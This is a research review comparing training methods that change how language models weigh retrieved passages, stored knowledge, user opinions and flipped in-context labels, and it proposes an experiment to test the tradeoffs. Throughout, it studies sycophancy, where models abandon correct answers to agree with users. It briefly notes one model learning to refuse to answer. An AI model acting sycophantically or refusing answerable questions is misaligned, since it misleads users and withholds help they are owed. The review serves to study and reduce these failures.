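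More recent work has made this rule easier to train at scale. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, automatically produced 99,094 questions with altered passages. In one passage, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", so the correct answer is Amritsar, and Chicago, his real birthplace, is marked wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a reward that needs no answer key, because an evaluator judges only whether the context supports the answer, even if the answer seems false. Adding this reward to one for correct answers made a model follow altered passages more faithfully but slightly lowered its average accuracy.

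### Rewarding the true answer

ConFiQA can also be used to train the opposite behaviour. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes Knowledgeable-R1, a method that rewards the true answer whether the passage is accurate or false. Training used ConFiQA questions, half with accurate passages and half with false ones. A model that reads the passage about Bobby Moore is rewarded for answering Charles III, which Context-DPO trained models to reject.

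Knowledgeable-R1 builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If a false passage misleads every attempt, all the rewards are zero, so the advantages are zero too and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Knowledgeable-R1 has the model write more answers without the passage and adds them to the group, treating them as answers to the prompt with the passage. Suppose four answers written with the passage are wrong and four written without it are right. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and the right ones get +1. Training then makes the model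 more likely to give its stored answer even when the prompt includes the passage.

The method also reduces the penalty when the stored answer does worse than average, multiplying it by a number between 0.01 and 1. On ConFiQA, this number fell to 0.01 within eight training steps. A stored answer then received the full benefit when it was right but almost no direct penalty when it was wrong.

The next table gives accuracy averaged over ConFiQA's three kinds of question.

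| Model | Training | Accurate passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 68.8% | 10.9% |
| | GRPO | 78.3% | 24.2% |
| | Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| | GRPO | 80.1% | 38.8% |
| | Knowledgeable-R1 | 78.0% | 47.0% |

The researchers report no loss compared with the untrained models when the passage is accurate, but Knowledgeable-R1 scored up to 4.3 points below GRPO in four of the six comparisons with accurate passages. The researchers could close this gap and keep most of the benefit on false passages by giving more weight in training to answers written with the passage. Some of that benefit may come from better recall. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 28% of these questions correctly without a passage, so resisting false passages alone could hardly have brought it to 36.9%.

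Sorting the questions by whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer them unaided gives a more direct measure of stubbornness. On one set of multi-step questions, Knowledgeable-R1 raised accuracy from 46.5% under GRPO to 79.6% when the model could answer unaided and the passage was false. When the model could not answer unaided and the passage was right, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.1%. The gain outweighs the loss if both situations are equally common.

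But a model could achieve it by learning to keep any answer it is confident of, without assessing whether the passage is correct. When the passage was right and the model was wrong, the model probably lacked the fact, since the passages contain well-known information. The test barely covers the harder case, in which the model is confident of a fact that has gone out of date. A model trained this way might reject the notice that Australia's capital had moved.

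Rewarding only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that training small reasoning models this way with GRPO made their written steps less faithful to the passage, even when their answers were correct. Rewarding the individual steps as well reduced the problem.

### Two kinds of document conflict at once

Retrieved documents may contradict one another as well as the model. In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on both kinds of conflict and found that improving performance on one could harm performance on the other. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions from ConflictBank, scored from 0 to 100 by how many words an answer shares with the target.

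| Training | Documents contradict each other | Documents contradict memory |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on both together | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| GRPO on conflicts between documents, then conflicts with memory | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| GRPO on conflicts with memory, then conflicts between documents | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Training on one kind of conflict and then the other favoured whichever came last. Mixing them avoided this, but the kind that produces larger advantages then has more influence on each update. ReCon compares the average size of the advantages for the two kinds. If the gap is large, it takes questions from the kind with smaller advantages that the model has recently failed every time, and generates extra attempts at them. Each extra attempt restarts partway through a failed answer, at a point where the model's uncertainty suddenly rose.

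Both steps contributed. The score on conflicts with memory was only 74.2 when Ma and colleagues made extra attempts regardless of the kind of conflict, and 76.3 when they restarted from the beginning of an answer. ReCon's advantage was less consistent on Llama-3.1-8B, where Knowledgeable-R1 scored slightly higher on conflicts with memory (77.9 against 77.0) but much lower on conflicts between documents (67.7 against 79.7).

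ReCon selects which questions a model should train on more. The reward is 1 if the model's answer matches a target answer and 0 otherwise, so the choice of targets determines whether the model learns to rely on the context or on its memory.

### Arbitrary symbols instead of labels

When a model's priors override the examples in its prompt, the fix is to train it on labels that have no usual meaning. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, a training prompt might show several favourable film reviews labelled "Foo" and several unfavourable ones labelled "Bar", followed by a new favourable review. The model is trained to answer "Foo", which it can work out only from the examples because the prompt contains no instruction and the labels don't describe the task.

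The researchers built such prompts from 22 datasets, with 2 to 10 examples per label and about 30,000 possible labels, including numbers, words and strings of letters. They trained three sizes of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned family that had failed to follow flipped labels, and tested them on new tasks with new symbols. In this table, the tests of arbitrary and natural labels included instructions.

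| Model | Natural labels, before and after | Arbitrary labels, before and after | Gain on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9% → 57.6% | 42.4% → 58.2% | 26.5 points |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3% → 75.5% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 33.7 points |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2% → 84.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% | 34.0 points |

Symbol tuning made the models better at following flipped labels, even though its training data contained none. After training, all three sizes followed the flips about as well as the corresponding models without instruction tuning. They did much better than chance on some datasets, but their average across datasets was not significantly better than guessing. Symbol tuning mostly stopped the models from relying on the labels' usual meanings, but it did not make them reliably adopt the reversed ones.

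A model could learn from this training to ignore what labels normally mean. It would then do well with labels like "Foo" and "Bar" but lose useful information when the labels were ordinary words. This may have happened to the smallest model, which dropped 6.3 points on natural labels. The researchers suggest that it overfitted and overrode its prior knowledge. The larger models lost nothing on natural labels, so they must have learned something more selective. All three models also improved at inferring simple operations on lists of numbers from examples, by 3.6 to 18.2 points. The training included no such tasks, so the models probably became better at learning from examples in general.

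The training needed little compute. A thousand steps took about 16 minutes on 64 of Google's chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. These results come from a model family several generations old, so they are weak evidence about what the same training would do to a current model.

### The same answer with and without an opinion

Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced an early fix for sycophancy in 2023, using synthetic data in which a claim's truth is independent of the user's view. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. An item might contain a favourable film review, a user's claim that it isn't favourable, and a question about whether it is. The loss favours the true answer, and users across the dataset are right no more often than chance, so agreeing with them doesn't help.

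A model could learn from this data to ignore the user's opinion, which is the correct response to the data under Bayes' rule. If users state a claim equally often whether it is true or false, the log-likelihood ratio of their remark is zero. In real conversations, users know some things, so the ratio is often above zero. The data therefore doesn't train a model to decide how much weight to give an informed opinion.

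Irpan and colleagues trained models without an answer key. They recorded a model's answer to a question such as "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4". They then added a user's preference for a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trained the model to give its original answer. Because the model being trained produces the targets, they are never worse than what it can already do.

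They tried this in two ways. One fine-tunes the model to reproduce its earlier response word for word. The other trains on the residual stream, before the model has written anything:

loss = average of ‖h(question with opinion) − h(question alone)‖²

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and position, and the values for the question alone come from the original model. The average covers all layers, but only the positions in the ending that both versions of the prompt share.

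An experiment without training suggested that matching the residual stream would work. Irpan and colleagues copied the activations from the plain question into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the version with an opinion. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%, so the opinion evidently affects the answer through several layers.

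They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both methods increased the models' resistance to wrong suggestions by similar amounts, and neither lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Fine-tuning on the model's own responses even improved MMLU scores slightly in the two 27-billion-weight models. Training on older responses from GPT-3.5 generally did worse on both measures. DPO, which trained the models to favor the response to the plain question over the response to the opinion, was very effective in the smallest model but was the least effective method in Gemini.

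Consistency training most directly teaches a model to ignore the cue. Its target is the model's original answer, even if that answer was wrong, so it rewards persistence instead of accuracy. Because the user always prefers a wrong option, a model could also do well by avoiding whatever the user suggests. That shortcut fails on Wei and colleagues' data. The sycophancy test again used only wrong suggestions, and the accuracy test used none, so neither measured whether the models would still accept a sound correction.

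### Training on the size of an update

The other fixes specify which answer to give. Atwell and colleagues instead try to correct how far a model's probabilities move. Their simplest method, calibration, adjusts the numbers a model states without changing the model. They use known outcomes to correct its priors, then apply the same correction to its estimates after evidence:

new odds = stated odds × (corrected prior odds / stated prior odds)

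Calibration corrects a model's prior but doesn't change how much the model updates on evidence. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to events that happen 60% of the time, so its prior odds are 4 when they should be 1.5. After seeing evidence, it assigns 90%, or odds of 9. The formula lowers these odds to 3.375, or about 77%. The evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25 both before the correction (9/4) and after it (3.375/1.5).

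Calibration also leaves the log-odds gap between the model's estimate and the one Bayes' rule requires unchanged, because it shifts both by the same amount. Atwell and colleagues report that the error fell, but they measured it in probabilities, and the same log-odds gap is a smaller difference in probability near 0% or 100% than near 50%. As expected, calibration hardly affected sycophancy. In Llama-3.2-3B, the extra shift for a user's opinion went from 0.62 to 0.61.

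Two training methods, BayesSFT and BayesDPO, do change the model. A typical item describes a negotiation, adds evidence that both sides are willing to compromise, and asks for the probability of a deal. BayesSFT uses 600 of the model's own estimates, chosen because they were closest to what Bayes' rule required. It fine-tunes the model to give the same estimate, say 70%, whether the prompt contains no opinion, a third party's prediction or the user's prediction. BayesDPO shows the model two estimates and trains it to prefer the one closer to the Bayesian value.

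They tested both on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The table shows how far a prediction moved the model's log-odds. The targets were the same with and without a prediction, so perfect training would bring every figure to zero.

| Version | Shift for a third party | Extra shift for the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

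BayesSFT nearly eliminated the extra shift for the user, but about two thirds of that reduction came from the model responding more to third parties. When Atwell and colleagues instead sampled five estimates for each question, BayesSFT raised the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO lowered it to 0.34. Both methods still brought the model's estimates closer to the Bayesian values overall.

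The methods are meant to teach a model to weigh the support, and they do reward it for responding sensibly to the evidence about the negotiation. But they give a speaker's prediction no weight, so a model that ignored every speaker would score as well as one that had learned to judge them.

### When a reward can teach a model to switch

To test whether a reward can teach a model to weigh evidence, researchers need to know when switching is the right choice. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which they controlled the prior. In a typical puzzle, a key normally opens a chest but jams 20% of the time. In 5% of games the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. After k failures of the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

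0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Switching to the hammer becomes the better choice at about 44%, so the model earns the most reward by trying the key twice and then switching, rather than by always persisting or always switching.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer about as often as the formula suggests, 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Afterwards, the rates were 10% and 77%. Rewarding success made the models more likely to persist when the evidence was weak and to switch when it was strong. They won more often, although their choices no longer matched the probabilities.

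This worked only if the models already switched often enough for training to reward it. When the hammer appeared in at most one in 232 of the relevant decisions in the original training text, none of 90 runs learned to switch. The reward kept reinforcing the key, and the chance of choosing the hammer fell by a quarter to a half. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned to switch.

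Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict whether a training run would succeed from the number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning. That number will not carry over to large language models, because the models in the study had at most 85 million weights and were trained only on the puzzles. The underlying limit applies to GRPO in general, because a group in which every attempt fails has no effect on the model. Knowledgeable-R1 gets around this limit by adding answers written without the misleading passage, and ReCon by returning to failed answers at the point where another choice might have succeeded.

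## Whether a fix for one failure helps or harms the others

A model trained to trust whatever its prompt contains should override documents less often, but it may also give in to users more often. Training it to ignore users' opinions should make it less sycophantic, but it may then reject their corrections along with their mistakes. Only a model that learns to weigh the support for a claim should improve on both failures. The effect on in-context examples with flipped labels is harder to predict. Trusting the context might help a model follow those labels, while ignoring opinions might make no difference, since the examples don't contain any.

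Many studies test a fix only on the failure it targets. Irpan and colleagues, for instance, tested their consistency training on users' wrong suggestions but not on correct ones. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which studies models that take audio input, scores resistance to misleading feedback and acceptance of correct feedback separately, but it defines its fix only in terms of resistance.

### Prompts and steering

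Shapira and colleagues also tried fixes that leave the weights unchanged, using their test in which users and trustworthy sources make right and wrong suggestions. They added one of two system prompts, both of which mentioned only the user. One gently asked the model to check a user's claim before agreeing, and the other told it to treat such claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back. They also tried activation steering in the open models.

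These fixes made the models less likely to adopt the user's answers, but also less likely to adopt the trustworthy source's answers. The two drops were correlated at 0.87 in the four leading models and 0.90 in the two open ones. The models already differed in the same way without any fix, with Claude Opus 5 resisting both users and sources far more than Claude Sonnet 5 did.

The correlations don't show that the two drops were the same size, or that a more selective fix is impossible. A strong prompt that lowers both rates a lot and a weak one that lowers both a little would be enough to produce a high correlation. If each correlation compares one average per model and fix, it also uses only eight data points for the leading models and six for the open ones.

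Part of the effect may be a general loss of ability. The gentle prompt cut the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B yielded to users from 57.4% to 21.8%, but it also cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 57.0% to 35.9%. In Qwen2.5-7B, it hardly reduced yielding, from 51.3% to 48.3%, yet still lowered the MMLU score by 10 points. Training could be more selective than a short instruction, so these results are only indirect evidence about training fixes.

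### Training on claims from users and documents

Li and colleagues, who compared the influence of users and documents in 27 models, also fine-tuned two of them. In their mixed training, 30% of the questions came without a claim, and the rest came with right or wrong claims from a user, a document or both. They trained a control version only on questions without claims.

The next table gives the share of correct answers that each model kept against a wrong claim, and the share of correct claims it adopted when its own answer was wrong. The last column, calculated from these rates, is the log-odds of adopting a correct claim minus the log-odds of abandoning a correct answer. It helps to separate better judgment from reluctance to change answers. For example, if a fix lowers the rate of adopting correct claims from 90% to 60% and the rate of abandoning correct answers from 60% to 20%, the difference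 stays at 1.8. The model changes its answer less often but is no better at telling correct claims from wrong ones.

| Model | Training | Keeps correct answer | Adopts correct claim | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| | Control | 0.31 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| | Mixed | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.7 |
| | Control | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.8 |
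| | Mixed | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.0 |

After the mixed training, Qwen rejected 35% of correct claims, up from 8%, and Llama rejected 35%, up from 14%. Li and colleagues write that both kinds of training maintained "a high willingness to accept corrections", which is fair for the control but hard to defend for the mixed training given these increases. Both models became slightly better at telling right claims from wrong ones, but the control accounts for much of that gain. Mostly, the models became more reluctant to accept claims in general.

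The training data may explain this. When the claims in an example didn't conflict, they were right only 60% of the time, and nothing in the prompt showed which ones were right. A model could do better just by relying less on claims in general. The comparison is also imperfect because training improved the models' unaided answers, so the rates before and after training cover somewhat different questions.

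More reluctance can still be useful if many claims are wrong. Judging by the accuracies Li and colleagues report for prompts with only right or only wrong claims, the mixed training beats the control unless more than about 80% of claims are right. A developer with a well-curated document collection might therefore be better off without the mixed training. Li and colleagues don't report the fine-tuned models' results separately for users and documents, so the loss could be larger for one than for the other.

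### Resistance and acceptance as separate targets

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to resist persuasion, to accept it, or to do each when appropriate. They had two models argue about trivia questions and used DPO to favour replies that led to more correct answers. In the test, half the arguments opposed a right answer and half supported correcting a wrong one.

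| Training | Mistral-7B resists | Mistral-7B accepts | Llama-3.1-8B resists | Llama-3.1-8B accepts | Llama-3.1-70B resists | Llama-3.1-70B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

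Training only for resistance lowered each model's acceptance by 40 to 48 points. It didn't make the largest model more resistant on average, and that model's results varied widely between runs, partly because it sometimes learned to refuse to answer. Balanced training made all three models much more resistant, while acceptance fell by 6 points in Mistral and rose in both Llama models. These results are better than those of Li and colleagues, perhaps because arguments contain more to evaluate than a bare claim does.

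But the balanced model apparently learned to accept whichever answer its prior favoured, and may not have learned to judge the arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would switch with about 96% accuracy using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. The speakers' apparent confidence made no significant difference. Relying on the prior works for trivia, where the model often rates the right answer as plausible once someone mentions it. But as with Knowledgeable-R1, it could make a model reject documents about facts that have changed. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues didn't test this.

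Ma and colleagues ran the closest test of the trade-off between resisting users and accepting corrections from documents. They trained separate versions of four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to keep a correct answer after a user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?", to correct a wrong answer after reading a reference note, or to do both. They tested each version on four sets of questions, for 16 results per kind of training.

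Training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 results. In nine of those 12, the model also became less likely to correct itself, either when it received the note alone or when the user presented the note's content as a personal view. These losses ranged from tiny to severe. Llama-3.1-8B yielded 32.9 points less often on fact-checking questions but used the note 53.7 points less often. It yielded 41.9 points less often on questions about lesser-known subjects and used the note 9.6 points more often. Qwen3-8B, which had yielded only 17% of the time before training, yielded more often on all four sets.

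Training for both goals at once improved both in nine of the 16 results, but only one of those nine came from Qwen. The trade-off is common in small models but not inevitable. Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the two behaviours by removing the overlap between their steering directions, which produced modest gains in some models.

Balancing the training data isn't enough if the examples are too narrow. *Are You Sure?* (2023) describes fine-tuning Mistral-7B on challenges to its answers, where it had to change some answers and confirm others. With examples from only one task, challenges reduced the model's accuracy more than they had before training. With three tasks and 40 kinds of challenge, accuracy fell by 5 to 12 points, compared with 10 to 27 before training.

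### Corrections that come from users

Anti-sycophancy training seems most likely to do harm when the user's suggestion is correct. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested such suggestions in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had the user reply, "I think the answer is [correct answer]", followed by "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on synthetic data that promotes disagreement with mistaken users accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections.

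Beigi and colleagues' method, SMART, uses reinforcement learning to reward each reasoning step for reducing uncertainty about the right answer. Models trained this way accepted 65% to 80% of the corrections and were much less sycophantic than the fine-tuned ones. Models given no extra training but asked to think step by step accepted 61% to 75% but remained highly sycophantic.

SMART is the best evidence here that training can reduce sycophancy without making a model reject users' corrections. However, Beigi and colleagues don't report how often the original models accepted corrections without the step-by-step prompt, so it is unclear how much the synthetic data lowered that rate. The test also rewards accepting corrections that are right rather than ones that are well supported, since the user gives no reason and admits to being unsure.

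### Sycophancy after training to trust the prompt

No published study appears to have tested sycophancy after training that rewards answers from altered passages, such as Context-DPO. The closest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained a version of each model solely to use reference notes. This training achieved its aim in 13 of the 16 results. The predicted harm, that the model would yield more often to users' wrong suggestions, occurred in seven of those 13. Llama-3.1-8B yielded 20.7 points more often on questions about misconceptions but 26.4 points less often on lesser-known subjects.

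An experiment in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) showed that simply rewarding a model for following hints can make it respond to a source that supplies no information, which is another reason to expect some harm.

Developers may be able to increase a model's trust in only one part of the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag in its system prompt as existing knowledge. With 10,000 training facts, the model acted on new false facts without mentioning the tag in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9%. When a user then asked whether the model was sure and said that authoritative sources disagreed, the trained model kept to the tagged fact more often than the original model did. In this case, increasing trust in the prompt didn't make the model defer more to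 the user.

This shows that a model can learn to trust a particular channel rather than everything in its context. The experiment isn't quite a test of sycophancy, because the tagged facts were false and the user was right to object. A retrieval system could mark its documents in a similar way, but a model trained like this would still follow a false document in the trusted channel.

### Flipped labels

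Researchers have barely tested the link between sycophancy and flipped labels. The fine-tuning in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) made Flan-PaLM models 4.7% to 10.0% less likely to match a user's opinion. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* restored the ability to follow flipped labels in the same model family. Testing each paper's fine-tuned models on the other paper's task would have shown whether either fix affected the other failure.

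The closest evidence comes from Shapira and colleagues, who tested whether models could learn arbitrary labels under an anti-sycophancy prompt. With the gentle prompt, Llama's accuracy fell from 90% to 83% on film reviews and from 42% to 29% on news topics, but Qwen's rose from 62% to 72% on the reviews and from 35% to 39% on the topics. Steering cut Llama's accuracy on the reviews to 67%. These tests were small and provide little evidence about flipped labels. However, the pruning experiment hardly changed the learning of arbitrary labels, which suggests that a well-targeted fix could leave it intact.

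### Which combinations researchers have tested

The table below covers training only. "Untested" means that there appears to be no published result.

| What the training rewards | Accepting sound evidence or a correction | Resisting a user's false claim | Following flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the supplied passage or note | Helped | Mixed | Untested |
| Keeping the true stored answer against a false passage | Mixed | Untested | Untested |
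| Keeping an answer under pressure | Harmed, with exceptions | Helped, with exceptions | Untested |
| Resisting and accepting, in mixed examples | Mixed | Helped, with exceptions | Untested |
| Reasoning steps that lead to the right answer | Mixed | Helped | Untested |
| Learning arbitrary labels from examples | Untested | Untested | Helped |

The entries come from different models and tests, so they are not directly comparable. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the training studies used a current leading model.

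### An experiment to fill the gaps

A better experiment would start with one instruction-tuned model and train a separate copy for each row of the table, using the same number of examples for each. It would need a control copy trained on plain questions, because Li and colleagues found that such training alone makes a model more resistant. It would also need a copy trained to weigh support, which no row of the table clearly represents.

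To train that copy, researchers could state how often each source has been right and reward the model for updating by the amount Bayes' rule requires. For a question with four options, a source that is right with probability r and spreads its errors evenly should change the log-odds of the answer it names by

ln(3r / (1 − r))

This is zero at r = 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, and about 3.3 at r = 90%. The source should be a user in half the examples and a document in the other half, with the same range of reliability for each. Otherwise, the model could learn to believe documents and ignore users regardless of the support for either.

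Current models fall well short of this formula. Raising a source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the shift in log-odds by 5.9, but *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* reports increases of only 1.46 for a Qwen model and 0.40 for a Gemma model. On average, both models also moved towards the source's answer when its stated accuracy was no better than chance.

Every copy would then answer the same test questions with no claim and with eight kinds of claim, which could come from a user or a document, have strong or weak support, and be true or false. Varying truth separately from support makes it possible to score an update by the evidence the model had. Two rates matter most:

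- The warranted update rate is the share of strongly supported claims that lead the model to change to the supported answer.
- The unwarranted update rate is the share of weakly supported claims that lead it to change its answer.

Researchers should report both rates separately for users and documents, along with the difference in their log-odds. They should subtract the answer changes that occur when they only repeat the question. Some documents should describe events after the model's training, to test whether a model that resists false claims can still accept surprising true ones.

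For flipped labels, the researchers would show each copy between 0 and 128 examples and record how many it needed before it preferred the reversed meaning. They would also have to check its accuracy with ordinary labels, because a fix that damaged the model could look like progress if it made the answers more random. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, for example, models fine-tuned on fewer than ten examples seemed to beat prompting on a flipped task only because their answers were closer to random.

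The copy trained to weigh support would give the most informative result, because its training would contain no flipped labels. If it needed fewer examples than the control to adopt flipped labels, and still used ordinary labels correctly, it would probably have learned something about evidence that applies beyond claims from users and documents.
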